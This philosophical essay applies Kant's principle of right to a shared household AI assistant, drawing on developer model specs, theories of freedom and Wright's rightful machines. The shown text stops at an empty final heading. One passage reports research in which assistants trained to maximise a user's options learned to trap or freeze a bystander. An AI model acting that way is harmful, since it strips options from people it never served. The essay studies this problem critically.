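# Kant's universal principle of right as a rule for AI systems that serve many users

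## What the principle says and the problem it is meant to solve

The philosopher Immanuel Kant set out the universal principle of right in the *Metaphysics of Morals* in 1797. Under this principle, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a law that applies to all alike. Kant was thinking of people who live close together and cannot avoid affecting one another, and he used the principle to work out which duties a state may enforce. In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2022) argued that people who build highly autonomous machines should hold them to the same standard.

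An AI assistant with several users faces a version of Kant's problem. Its users may want things that cannot all happen, and helping one can change what the others are able to do. The assistant also affects people who never gave it instructions. The rule "Do what the user wants" can work for one user, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should do when several users disagree.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen rent a flat together and share one assistant. It can make bookings, pay from their connected accounts, lock and unlock doors, and read and delete messages and files. One Friday, Ana tells the assistant to book the living room for a party. Ben tells it to keep the room free because he has an exam the next morning. Chen wants it to buy drinks from the household account, which all three pay into. Dora, who lives next door and hears most of what goes on in the living room, gives the assistant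 no instructions but wants to sleep.

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an AI system acts on. Ana, Ben and Chen are principals, and so are the company that trained the model and the company that built the household app on it. Dora is a third party. Kant wrote about persons, and Wright's main example is the self-driving car, so applying the principle to a shared household assistant extends both accounts.

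### How developers rank principals

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. It centers on a chain of command, which gives every policy and instruction an authority level that decides which one applies when two conflict, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains. Since September 2025, the levels from highest to lowest have been root, system, developer, user and guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Root rules are fixed, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules also come from OpenAI but can vary by product. Developers are the customers who build applications on the model, users are the people who talk to it, and guidelines are defaults that even context can override.

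OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi compared it with the previous version and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model within the limits set by both.

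This order settles a conflict between Ana and the company behind the household app, but not one between Ana and Ben, whose messages have the same rank. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a later message overrides any earlier instruction at the same level that it contradicts, and thezvi reports the same rule from the 2026 text.

Following the latest instruction makes good sense for a single person, since it is usually the best evidence of what she now wants. The hard cases that thezvi discusses involve conflicts between one user's own instructions. A user tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse, and later orders a lava cake. If she adds that she is overriding her earlier instruction, the model places the order. If she doesn't, it checks with her first.

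The rule works differently between two people. If Ana books the living room at nine, Ben cancels at 9:05, and Ana books it again at 9:06, the room goes to whoever types last. This is a problem because, as Kant writes in a passage that Wright quotes, a person cannot do himself wrong in what he decides about himself, but he can always wrong someone else when he makes arrangements about them. A later message from Ana can properly cancel her own earlier one, but being later gives it no authority over Ben.

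OpenAI's assistant has more to go on than the timing of messages. In 2025 OpenAI instructed it to look for conflicts between instructions, including unstated ones, and to resolve them by what the higher authority and the overall purpose of the situation imply. Where goals are unclear and the assistant can act in the world, it should err on the side of caution and limit irreversible harm. The developer can also step in, since developer instructions outrank user messages. The makers of the household app could write that no flatmate may cancel another's booking, but they would need a reason for choosing that rule over another. In the 2025 version, a message also has fields for its role, recipient and content but none for which of several users wrote it, so all three flatmates are labelled "user".

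Dora's position is weaker. If she emails Ana to ask for quiet and the assistant reads the email, the email is a tool output, which has no authority of its own in the 2025 version. That version did protect her through a root-level instruction, which no user could override, that the assistant prefer the approaches least disruptive to users and non-users alike. Infobae and thezvi both report that the October 2026 version moved the section on side effects down to user level, where users can explicitly override it. So Ana may now be able to waive a protection that exists partly for Dora's sake. thezvi regrets the change, though he also relays the view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. OpenAI's red lines against severe harm are unchanged, but a loud party is far less serious than the harms they cover.

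*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic on 21 January 2026, describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models. It names Anthropic, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users as Claude's principals, and offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. Both companies therefore sort people by whether they make the model, build with it or use it. Ana, Ben and Chen are all users, and these classes alone do not rank them against one another.

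### Rules that exclude and objectives to maximise

One way to handle equal users without ranking them is to estimate how much each action benefits or harms each person and choose the action with the highest total. This approach maximises an objective, whereas a permissibility rule excludes some actions before the assistant ranks the rest by usefulness. Let A be the set of available actions and u(a) the usefulness of an action a. A maximiser picks the action in A with the highest u(a). A system with a permissibility rule first cuts A down to a smaller set P of permitted actions, then picks the action in P with the highest u(a).

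An assistant that maximises total value can choose an option that a permissibility rule would exclude, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Somebody has broken the washing machine, and Ana asks the assistant to read Ben's private messages to find out whether he did it. Suppose that reading them is worth 5 to Ana, 4 to Chen and −6 to Ben, a total of 3. Asking Ben outright is worth 1 each to Ana and Chen and 0 to Ben, a total of 2. The maximiser therefore reads the messages. A designer who dislikes this result might add a penalty of 4 for every breach of privacy, which lowers the total for reading to −1, so the maximiser asks Ben instead. But if Ana and Chen each gained 8 from reading the messages, the total would be 6 even after the penalty, and the maximiser would read them again. Large enough gains to Ana and Chen can outweigh any finite penalty. If a permissibility rule excludes reading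 Ben's messages without his consent, the option stays excluded however much Ana and Chen would gain.

Such a rule occasionally blocks an action that would have done a great deal of good. People who care only about the total good will call that a defect. The usual reply is that the total doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed, and here Ben bears the loss and gets none of the gain. Wright observes that principles of justice typically bar violating one person's rights to achieve a greater good, even one as large as saving many lives.

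Developers already use rules that, like Kant's principle, exclude actions regardless of the good they might do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires the assistant to stay within the scope of action it has agreed with the user, even when an out-of-scope action seems to be in the user's best interest. The Spec also forbids the assistant from setting out to benefit humanity directly unless somebody instructs it to. Unlike these rules, Kant's principle was made for disputes between equals.

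### The text of the principle

Kant states the principle at 6:230 (volume 6, page 230 of the standard German edition of his works). In the translation Wright uses, an action is right if it "can coexist with the freedom of every other under universal ...". In a second version, it is right if "on its maxim" each person's freedom of choice can coexist with everyone's freedom "in accordance with a universal law". A maxim is the policy on which a person acts.

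In the principle, "freedom" means external freedom, which is independence from being constrained by another person's choice, not mastery of one's own inclinations. Kant scholars disagree about what counts as constraint. "Universal" means that the law gives everyone in the same position the same permissions. "Law" does not mean a statute. Guyer, in *The Moral Foundation of Right*, describes Kant's idea of right as the test of whether an actual state's laws are legitimate, which it could not be if it merely repeated those laws.

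To apply the principle, one finds a general law that would permit an action to everybody and checks whether everyone could have that freedom at the same time. Suppose Ana tells the assistant to lock the front door against Ben whenever she wants the flat to herself. The general law would be that any flatmate may lock out any other at will. Each of the three could then enter their own home only as long as the other two let them, so the action fails because nobody would be independent of the others' choice. If Ana instead tells the assistant to lock her own bedroom, the general law would be that everyone may lock their own bedroom. That law leaves everyone equally free, so the action passes, provided that the bedroom is hers.

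The living room on Friday night is a harder case, because "whoever books first gets it", a rota and a majority vote could each hold equally for all three people. Ana's booking is fine under the first law but may not be under the others. Equality before a general law therefore doesn't always single out one law, and an assistant that used the principle would need some way to notice when this happens.

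A decision about permission is also a decision about duties and rights because, as Wright points out, each can be defined in terms of the others. A person is permitted to do something to someone else if she has no duty to him not to do it, and he has a claim against her if she owes him a duty. If Ana may not lock Ben out, she owes him a duty not to, and he has a claim against her that she not do it.

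The principle contains no word for "most" or "greatest", though Kant had earlier come closer to a maximising formula. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, in a sentence that Guyer places at the head of his book, he calls for a constitution that provides for "the greatest human freedom" compatible with the freedom of others. By 1797 he asks only whether an action can coexist with everyone's freedom. Happiness is not the goal in either text. Kant held that a state treats its citizens paternalistically if it takes their happiness as its proper aim, and the same objection would apply to an assistant that overruled Ben for his own good.

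### What the principle leaves out

Just before stating the principle, Kant narrows the subject in three ways, each of which excludes something a helpful assistant would normally consider.

Right concerns only outward relations between persons, in which one person's actions can affect another. It does not cover what people think and feel. If Ana spends an hour telling the assistant how much she despises Ben, she does him no wrong in Kant's sense, however unkind she is. The principle's mention of a maxim is a little awkward because duties of right do not depend on motives. Kant addresses this a page later, where he says that nobody may demand that a person adopt the principle as her own maxim, and that she can be indifferent to other people's freedom as long as her outward actions do not infringe it. This makes the principle easier to apply to a machine, whose motives, if it has any, are hard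 to establish. Because right holds between persons, when the assistant locks a door on Ana's instruction, the natural way to extend the test is to look at what Ana is doing to Ben by means of the assistant.

Right also concerns choice, not wish. For Kant, a person chooses something when she is aware that she can bring it about by acting; if she merely wants it, she wishes for it. Chen wishes that Ana would lend him money for the rent. When she refuses, he doesn't get his wish, but he can still do everything he could already do with his own means. Kant says explicitly that need counts for no more than wish here, which a reader may well find harsh. The assistant wrongs nobody by declining to move Ana's money to Chen's account, even if Chen needs it badly and Ana would hardly notice.

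Finally, right concerns the form of the relation between two people's choices, whatever ends they pursue. Kant's example is a man who buys goods to resell them. Whether the sale was rightful depends on whether both sides dealt freely, not on whether he makes a profit. In the flat, then, the assistant may not give Ben the living room on the ground that an exam matters more than a party. Adding up benefits, by contrast, would require estimating the exam's importance first. The restriction also runs against common sense, and most flatmates would probably give priority to the exam. They remain free to agree to that, but the assistant may not decide it for them.

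### Innate and acquired right, right and virtue

Kant recognises only one right that people have simply by being human. This innate right is freedom, which he defines at 6:237 as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", as far as it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. Wright takes this last condition to mean that the right has no definite content outside a system of equal rights, so Ana cannot first work out how free she is and then see how much freedom is left for Ben.

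All other rights are acquired through some act, such as taking possession of a thing or making a contract. Dora's right not to be held prisoner in her home is innate. Ben acquired his right to his bicycle by buying it, and Ana acquired her right to her bedroom through a lease. Most of what a household assistant does, such as paying, booking and deleting files, involves acquired rights. In these cases, the universal principle cannot determine what the assistant may do until somebody has established what belongs to whom.

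A duty of right is one that others may enforce and that a person can satisfy by outward conduct alone. Duties of virtue concern ends and motives, and nobody may enforce them. Wright illustrates the difference with promises. Morally, one ought to keep them all, but only a promise that meets the public criteria for a contract, such as offer and acceptance, creates a duty of right. A person who performs the contract purely out of fear of a lawsuit has fully discharged that duty. Helping others is generally a duty of virtue, but a legislature can turn a precisely defined part of it into a duty of right. Wright's example is a Minnesota statute on giving assistance at the scene of an accident.

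The boundary is not always where people expect it. Guyer recounts Kant's view of a servant whose agreed wage has lost value through inflation: paying him more may be the decent thing to do, but he has no enforceable claim to it. By the same reasoning, if the rent goes up and Chen's share, fixed by agreement a year ago, is now unfairly low, he may keep paying the old amount. Some Kant scholars hold that right, the enforceable part of conduct, is independent of morality. Guyer argues that it follows directly from the value at the base of Kant's ethics, the freedom of human beings to set their own ends, and that right is the part of morality that governs actions that could interfere with that freedom in others. An assistant could satisfy the principle on either view through outward conformity alone, but only on Guyer's view would a violation automatically be a moral wrong.

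In the state of nature, Kant's term for life without public laws and courts, people may sincerely disagree about their rights. Each person may do what seems right and good to her, and nobody has the standing to decide for the others, so acquired rights are only provisional. They become conclusive in the civil condition, where public laws, courts and enforcement bind everyone. Only the united will of all, which Kant calls the omnilateral will, can impose binding rules on everybody. The will of a private party, whether Ana, a landlord or a software company, is unilateral. The three flatmates already live in a civil condition, since their country has tenancy law and courts. A judge could say whose bedroom is whose or whether Ben may be locked out. A judge or statute is much less likely to have settled who gets the living room on a Friday night.

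## What counts as external freedom

Ana wants to play loud music in her bedroom, and Ben, in the next room, wants quiet. If the assistant turns her speakers up, Ben can't study, but if it keeps them down, Ana can't listen at the volume she wants. Each can say that the other is limiting their freedom, and the universal principle of right doesn't help without a definition of freedom.

Kant's definition doesn't specify what counts as constraint by another's choice, and his readers interpret it differently. The interpretations surveyed in Brecher and Hirsch's *Law and Morality in Kant's Political Theory* (2025) include free choice as such, the ability to move about in space, being one's own master, and a claim against others that only positive law (the law a state has made) can fully realise. The survey traces the disagreement to Kant's own text, where the same term seems to cover both a capacity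 and a norm. The capacity is people's ability to direct their choices at outward objects such as doors and speakers. The norm governs how one person's choices may affect another's. An engineer might be able to measure the capacity, but sensors in the flat can't detect the norm.

Three readings of external freedom matter for the assistant. Freedom could be non-interference, meaning that people can do what they choose without others getting in the way. It could be independence, meaning that each person alone decides how to use her own body and belongings. Or it could be something that only laws can fully define, in which case the assistant often has to look up the rules before it can tell whether anyone is less free.

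### Non-interference and Hart's objection

Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known definition of freedom as non-interference, which is that a person is unfree to the extent that others stop him from doing what he could otherwise do. *The Right to Freedom* (Love, 2025) describes what usually follows from this definition. Its defenders mean it to be purely descriptive, so calling someone unfree doesn't imply that this is bad. On most versions all substantial interference counts, so someone who stops a murder makes the would-be murderer less free. People's freedoms therefore conflict, nobody can be completely free, and governments have to trade some freedoms for others.

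Kant's principle fits badly with this definition. If all interference reduces freedom, hardly any action can coexist with everyone's freedom. When Ana showers, for example, she reduces Ben's freedom because he can't use the shower at the same time. One fix is to look for the law that gives everyone the largest equal share of freedom. Love mentions Guyer as a prominent scholar who reads Kant in roughly this way, but she thinks this reading is mistaken. The fix would also turn the permissibility rule back into an objective to maximise.

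The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a more general difficulty in a 1973 article on John Rawls, whose theory of justice gave liberty priority over other values. When two liberties conflict, their extent alone doesn't show which should give way. Somebody has to judge which liberty is worth more, and they can't do so from the idea of liberty alone. Wright (2022), in *Kantian Freedom as “Purposiveness”*, notes that the Kant scholar Arthur Ripstein traces this objection to Samuel Taylor Coleridge, and that Rawls endorsed it in his later work.

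The music shows how the difficulty arises. Two possible rules would apply to all three flatmates alike. The loud rule lets everyone play music at any volume, and the quiet rule forbids music that carries through a wall. Cooking and laundry go on under either rule, so only the activities that depend on the choice of rule need counting. If Ana is loud whenever she is allowed to be and Ben never is, the loud rule lets Ana play records through her speakers, practise the trumpet and dance with friends, while the quiet rule lets Ben study and go to sleep early. Counting activities therefore favours the loud rule by three to two.

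Ben then points out that "studying" covers chemistry, history and Spanish, which are different activities. Ana replies that "playing records" covers jazz, punk, folk and techno.

| How they describe the activities | Loud rule adds for Ana | Quiet rule adds for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| As first listed | 3 | 2 |
| With studying split into three subjects | 3 | 4 |
| With records split into four styles as well | 6 | 4 |

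The winner changes twice although nothing in the flat has changed. Counting prohibitions instead of activities doesn't help, because the loud rule forbids nothing and would win automatically, as would a rule that let anyone lock anyone else out. Ben could say that sleep matters more than techno, and most people would agree, but importance, not extent, would then decide the matter, as Hart said would happen. An assistant that follows Kant can't make that argument, because right sets aside the ends people pursue.

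### Counting options by machine

Computer scientists still have a practical reason to count options. An assistant that has to guess what a person wants may guess wrong and pursue the wrong goal. Some researchers therefore train assistants to keep as many options open for the person as possible, whatever her goals. This approach resembles Kant's test in one respect, since it also ignores people's ends.

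The best-known measure is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues defined in 2005. Let X be the sequence of a person's next few actions and Y the state of the world afterwards. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Empowerment is the highest value of I(X; Y) that any way of choosing the actions can achieve. If Ben can reliably walk to any of eight rooms, his empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If somebody locks him in, there is only one outcome and his empowerment is zero. It is also zero if somebody carries him to one of the eight rooms at random, because his actions make no difference. Simply counting the rooms he might end up in would still give eight.

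Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, asked how such an assistant affects other people nearby. They built small grid worlds in which it helps one simulated person, the user, while another, the bystander, shares the grid. Each person earns a separate reward for reaching a star, in some versions after touching a key. Both can stand on the star at once, so they aren't competing. The assistant has no information about either person's goal. It learns by trial and error to raise one of four scores for the user: an estimate of her empowerment, the variance of the positions she ends up in, the number of states she can reach, or the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of her final state. All four are estimated as if the user moved at random, because the assistant has no information about how she really behaves.

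In one version, the assistant could push and pull the boxes next to it. It learned to free the user by pushing a box into the hallway the bystander needed, though stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much. It never pulled the box back, and the score didn't reward doing so. When the assistant could push but not pull, it helped the user less and disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. A third version, which had no body and could move any box on the grid, also disempowered the bystander. A fourth version added the ability to freeze the bystander for four time steps, which the assistant used more and more as training went on. In the example layouts for all four versions, each of the four scores led to a significant loss for the bystander.

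To check that this result didn't depend on where the goals were, the researchers generated 110 variants of the push-and-pull layout by moving the key and the star. An assistant trained on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway and the assistant could not block the way with the box.

Yang and colleagues also tried the simplest remedy, which is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, a better result than they had expected. However, the user earned significantly less reward than before. They also doubt that the remedy would scale to many bystanders, because the assistant would need to know what each one can do.

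We can't infer from these results how often the problem would occur in a real home. The researchers designed the layouts by hand, each with a bottleneck such as a narrow hallway. They also started the user trapped in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible. But nobody told the assistant to harm anyone, and nobody's goals conflicted. Dora, who gives the household assistant no instructions, is in much the same position as the bystander.

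The joint objective protects the bystander by counting her options, so Hart's difficulty applies to it too. The researchers fix the unit in advance, as squares on a grid, to avoid disputes over how to describe an activity. This makes the sums definite, but a square may still be worth more to one person than to another. The score also doesn't distinguish wrongs from ordinary bad luck. The bystander loses options when the assistant freezes her, but so does a shopper when someone ahead of him in the queue buys the last carton of milk.

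### Independence

Ripstein builds his reading of Kant on the difference between these two kinds of loss. According to Wright, this reading has enormously influenced recent scholarship. Ripstein defines freedom as your "capacity to choose the ends you will use your means to pursue", not as the ability to achieve your purposes unhindered. If someone buys the last milk in the shop, you will have to drink your coffee black, but you still decide what to do with your money. The buyer has changed only the circumstances in which you choose. Someone who handcuffs you interferes with your power to choose, because you can no longer use your own hands. Ripstein's most telling example is a dentist who secretly puts fluoride on the teeth of a patient who campaigns against fluoride. The patient may well be better off, but the dentist has used her body for a purpose she did not choose.

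If freedom is independence in this sense, one person's freedom need not reduce another's, because everyone can be in charge of their own means and nobody else's at the same time. There would then be no conflicting liberties to rank, so Hart's objection would fail. This reading also explains why counting options is a poor guide, since the milk buyer takes an option away without wronging anyone, while the dentist may wrong someone without taking any options away.

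The distinction works less well for the music. Ben still decides what to do with his desk and his books, so perhaps Ana has only changed the world in which he studies. But Ben could reply that he studies with his own mind, and that the noise stops him from using it in much the same way that handcuffs stop a pianist from using her hands. Both descriptions are plausible, and choosing between them already requires a view about how much noise a neighbour has to put up with.

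Wright argues that Ripstein's definition is both too narrow and too broad. It is too narrow because it leaves out threats. If a gunman orders you to dance, you dance to stay alive, and staying alive is your own end. Kant says that only you can make something your end, so the gunman has not chosen an end for you, yet he has plainly violated your freedom. Wright instead holds that a threat wrongfully restricts your options.

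The milk example shows why the definition is too broad. If you can't get milk anywhere else, you can no longer use your money to get milky coffee, and you can't rationally choose an end that you believe is out of reach. So the buyer did affect your capacity to choose ends. Wright suggests that we don't mind because we already assume that the milk in the shop wasn't yours. Ripstein could build such entitlements into his definition, but then he would be using rights to explain freedom, when he set out to do the reverse. Wright concludes that the account would either be circular or fail to give a new answer to Hart. The idea of equal freedom isn't enough to determine its own limits, because somebody has to specify the entitlements that mark where one person's freedom stops. The word "wrongfully" in Wright's own account of threats also presupposes some view of what is wrong, but this is less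 of a problem for a philosopher who doesn't expect freedom to determine everyone's rights on its own.

### Love's dilemma

A similar circle threatens people who define freedom as non-interference, and Love makes it one half of a dilemma. Her argument can be put in five steps:

1. Defenders of non-interference want a definition of freedom that makes no moral assumptions, fits our intuitions about who is free, and can serve as a foundation for moral theory.
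2. A definition either relies on some account of rights or responsibility to decide which interference counts, or it doesn't.
3. If it does, freedom can't be the foundation of that account without circularity.
4. If it doesn't, the definition conflicts with basic intuitions about freedom.
5. So no definition achieves everything that its defenders want.

Step 3 is clearest where a theory counts interference only when it stops people from doing what they have a right to do. Such a theory gives the sensible result that stopping an assault doesn't make the attacker unfree, but it can't then say that people have a right against assault because assault makes them unfree. Love thinks many less obvious cases have the same flaw. Some theorists count only obstacles that other people put in our way, or only those for which other people are responsible, and she argues that they need moral ideas to draw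 these lines. One might object that "a person did this" looks like a plain fact and is less obviously a moral claim than "a person had no right to do this". Love replies that nearly every obstacle has some human cause, so a theorist who counts only some of them needs a principle of responsibility to pick them out.

For step 4, Love considers defining freedom so that a person with more options is freer. But a patient with only one promising treatment still makes an important free choice when she accepts it, and a slave is unfree even if he has more options than he would have after his release. Ian Carter, a leading defender of the option-based view, replies that more options give people more impact on the world, and that slavery tends to reduce people's options. Love accepts the second point but finds it too weak, because it implies only that slavery tends to make people unfree. The dilemma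 won't persuade someone who isn't troubled by that, and Love grants that one can escape it by giving up one of the three aims.

She herself gives up on defining freedom without moral assumptions. On her Kantian view, each person has a right to direct her own will and nobody else's. People are free when others respect that right, so to ask whether Ben is free is to ask whether anyone has violated his rights. She calls this idea of freedom moral but not "moralized", because it doesn't depend on a separate list of rights. All other rights rest on the innate right to freedom.

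Whether this avoids the circle depends on the case. Suppose Ana has the assistant slip a sedative into Ben's tea. We can tell that this violates his right to direct his own will without knowing anything about leases or house rules, because the drug disables the capacity that the right protects. Here we can use Love's account to explain the wrong without assuming any further right.

With the music, however, Ben is unfree only if Ana has violated his right, and she has violated it only if her playing is inconsistent with his directing his own will. To decide that, we need to know whether directing his own will includes having a quiet room, which is the question we started with. Love herself says that innate right leaves many rights indeterminate, especially rights to things, and that people must settle them together through the state. Her example is street lighting, where a community weighs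 safety against light pollution. These are interests rather than rights, and the rule the community makes after weighing them determines people's rights. Her account therefore isn't circular as an explanation of where rights come from, but an assistant can't use it to decide a dispute before anyone has made the rule.

### Freedom that needs rules

Uleman (2004) had already made this dependence on rules central to her reading in *External Freedom in Kant's Rechtslehre*. (The *Rechtslehre*, or *Doctrine of Right*, is the part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* on enforceable duties.) She argues that, except in the simplest cases, we can't tell whether someone's freedom has been impaired without some system of rules, and eventually of positive law.

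On Uleman's reading, some losses don't count whatever the rules are, such as a roommate's unfulfilled wish for a share of her takeaway. She is also inclined to excuse people who get in each other's way by accident. A driver who takes the parking space you were heading for doesn't impair your freedom unless thwarting you was part of the aim. Similarly, Ana could play her records in the flat because she likes them, but not in order to drive Ben out. An assistant would often struggle to tell which motive Ana had, and considering motives is hard to reconcile with the idea that right concerns only outward conduct. Uleman adds that people who regularly compete for the same thing need rules of fair play.

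In her best example, she wants to fly a kite on a beach so full of sunbathers that she can't do it safely unless they move. Most people think she may not force them to. Physical force doesn't explain why, because the sunbathers also force her body to go where she doesn't want it to. She suggests that we are relying on a convention that whoever got there first may stay. That convention doesn't apply in a theatre, where someone who has sat in the front row for hours must get up for the person with the ticket, and it wouldn't apply on a stretch of beach set aside for kites.

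Uleman holds that a rule has authority only if it starts from everyone's equal claim to freedom and then takes account of facts about human life, such as people's need for space and the limited amount of it. She expects people to argue a great deal about those facts. The idea of freedom therefore comes before the law, and the law gives it definite content, so people's freedom isn't simply whatever the local rules make it. Love answers the charge of circularity in a similar way, but the two differ about the body. Love thinks that basic bodily rights follow from innate right and the fact that people have bodies. Uleman holds that even the right to personal security becomes definite only under a government, since in Kant's state of nature people may strike first at neighbours they have reason to fear. She allows that a few very simple wrongs, such as constantly putting one's body in another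 person's way, can be identified before there is a government.

The disagreement makes little difference in the flat, because laws already protect the flatmates' bodies. If Ana played music loud enough to damage Ben's hearing, she would wrong him on either view. At lower volumes, the answer depends on the rules. If the three have signed an agreement to keep quiet after ten, Ana's record interferes with Ben's freedom at half past ten but not at half past nine, even at the same volume. If they have no agreement and no noise law applies, neither Ana nor Ben can show from the idea of freedom alone that the other is in the wrong.

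## Wright's proposal for rightful machines

Kant held that a public authority has to settle disputes like the one over Ana's music. Wright applied this idea to machines in a 2018 master's thesis, developed it in a 2019 conference paper, *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, and returned to it in 2022 and 2023. She defines a rightful machine as an autonomous machine that conforms to principles of justice and legitimate public law. "Autonomous" here has its engineering sense, meaning that the machine learns for itself how to act in new situations to meet objectives that people have chosen.

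The wording varies from paper to paper, but these are the main steps of the argument:

1. People who live side by side affect one another, and their rights sometimes conflict. Reason alone can't settle every conflict, so reasonable people disagree about who has a right to what.
2. People are moral equals, so nobody has a natural authority to define other people's rights, enforce them or judge disputes about them.
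3. Therefore, anyone who imposes a private answer on the other party to such a dispute wrongs that person, however sincere the answer is.
4. Only the united will of all, acting through legitimate laws and courts, can settle the dispute without wronging anyone.
5. Therefore, where public law has settled a disputed right, its answer takes precedence over anybody's private ethical judgement.
6. The ethical views that someone builds into a machine are private judgements, whether they come from an engineer, a company or a crowd.
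7. Therefore, a machine must conform to right and public law before it acts on any ethical view.

Wright calls step 5 the priority of right. She doesn't state step 6 separately, but she needs it to get from a claim about people to a claim about machines.

Thomas Hobbes and John Locke also thought that people should let the state settle their disputes, but their reason was that everyone would be worse off otherwise. That reason is weak when breaking a particular law would do no damage. Kant's reason still applies in that case, because someone who ignores a legitimate settlement claims an authority over the other party that equals don't have over each other.

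Wright's 2019 paper shows how a car might behave if its manufacturer cared only about legal liability. Five people are crossing a motorway illegally, and the car can't brake in time. It can hit them, or swerve and kill a motorcyclist. If the state makes the manufacturer pay for every death regardless of fault, the manufacturer will program the car to swerve, because one death costs less than five. If people who were at fault can't claim compensation, the manufacturer will program the car to drive on. Wright argues that each state may rightfully enforce its own rule, even though the results are opposite.

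Wright later distinguished a rightful machine from one that merely minimises legal risk. Suppose it is illegal to record Dora through the wall, but the household assistant could do it without anyone ever finding out. A rightful machine still would not record her, though one that merely minimised legal risk might.

Step 4 is probably the easiest to dispute. None of the flatmates agreed to their country's tenancy law. Kant replies that a law is legitimate only if everyone could consent to it, and Wright follows him. Someone who thinks only actual consent binds people will reject this step and therefore the priority of right. Wright also accepts that the priority lapses when a law clearly violates people's basic equality, though people may disagree about when that happens.

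### Majority opinion and the Moral Machine experiment

Wright mainly argues against the idea that machines should do what most people think they ought to do. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results of the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey in which millions of people decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In each scenario, lives were at stake whether the car stayed in its lane or swerved. The characters varied in nine respects, including their age and sex, whether they were passengers, and whether they were jaywalking. The researchers pooled the answers to estimate how much each attribute mattered to people when everything else was equal.

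People most strongly preferred to spare more lives over fewer, and humans over animals. They also tended to spare the young over the old, women over men, those of high status over those of low status, and the fit over the overweight. These preferences varied somewhat between cultures.

Awad and colleagues wanted to start a public conversation, not to recommend that manufacturers program cars this way. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the experiment, went further and proposed that machines could make moral decisions by aggregating people's opinions, since even ethicists can't agree on the right answers.

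Wright objects that a majority can be wrong, as majorities have been about the rights of minorities, and that even a correct majority opinion isn't a law. Majority rule in a democracy owes its legitimacy partly to representative government, separate courts and respect for rights, and a survey has none of these. She also notes that the experiment never asked about race or ethnicity. Its designers seem to have assumed that a car shouldn't act on some preferences, however popular.

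Somebody has to program the car before any legislature acts, and the views of millions may be less arbitrary than those of one engineer, but both are private sources. Wright also points out that the surveyed preferences hold only when other things are equal, so status would seldom determine whom a car following them saved. When it did, a person who died because she was poor would still have a complaint that the car had not treated her as an equal.

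The flatmates could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Ana and Chen want the assistant to read Ben's messages, and they outvote him two to one. Nobody gave them authority over Ben's messages, and outvoting him doesn't give them that authority. If all three had agreed to make decisions about the living room by majority vote, those decisions would bind Ben because he had agreed to the procedure.

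### Footbridge and Driver

Wright tests the priority of right on two versions of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot made famous in 1967. In Driver, you are driving a trolley whose brakes have failed. It will kill five people on the main track unless you turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, which Judith Jarvis Thomson added later, you are standing next to a large man on a bridge above the track. If you push him off, he will die, but his body will stop the trolley and save the five. In surveys, about 90% of people say they would turn the trolley, and about 90% say they wouldn't push the man.

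Both choices give up one life to save five, so Foot asked how both answers could be rational. She suggested that negative duties, such as the duty not to kill, outweigh positive duties, such as the duty to help. Pushing the man breaks a negative duty to fulfil a positive one. The driver has only negative duties and will break one whatever she does, so she should break as few as possible.

Thomson replied that Foot still had to explain why negative duties should come first. Wright answers that the duty not to kill the large man is a duty of right that public law has already settled, while the duty to rescue the five is ethical. Most legal duties are negative, so Foot's distinction gives nearly the same results. But the duty to pay taxes is positive and legal, so on Wright's view it also takes priority.

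The law already gives the large man the right not to be killed for other people's benefit. Under the priority of right, the 10% who think it would be right to push him have to respect that law even if they think it is mistaken.

In 2019, Wright gave a different reason for the same verdict. Nobody can force another person to act ethically, because someone who is forced isn't acting for ethical reasons. So even if the large man had an ethical duty to jump, you couldn't make him fulfil it by pushing him. This argument doesn't depend on legislation, whereas the 2022 argument requires public law to have settled the man's right. Wright reduces this difference by adding that any legal system everyone could consent to would probably include that right.

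The difference between the 2019 and 2022 reasoning matters more in the flat. Suppose no law covers Ana's party on the night before Ben's exam. Under the 2019 reasoning, the assistant still may not force Ana to be considerate. The 2022 reasoning doesn't yet give Ana or Ben priority, because there is no public settlement for the assistant to defer to.

Driver is harder for Wright because the driver has legal duties on both sides: not to kill the person on the side track, and to take reasonable care not to run over the five. Wright argues that a driver can break a legal duty by failing to act. If you were driving a car towards five stranded people and the next lane was empty, staying in your lane would plainly break your duty to drive safely. Similarly, a household assistant that controls the heating is still operating it when it leaves it off all night.

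In *Kant on Trolleys and Autonomous Driving* (2022), Schmidt disagrees with Wright and argues that a Kantian driver may not kill one person to save five, so the trolley must stay on course. She holds that the duty not to kill innocent people is narrow, meaning that it leaves no latitude. The duty to save people is wide, so the driver can refrain from saving the five without violating it, and the two duties don't conflict. Wright could reply that a driver who stays on course runs the five over, which is worse than failing to save them. They therefore disagree mainly about whether staying on course counts as killing.

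Schmidt also asks whether the programmer of a self-driving car is more like the trolley driver or the bystander at the switch. The programmer didn't set the trolley in motion, but unlike the driver and the bystander, she has plenty of time to think.

### Is the fallback consistent?

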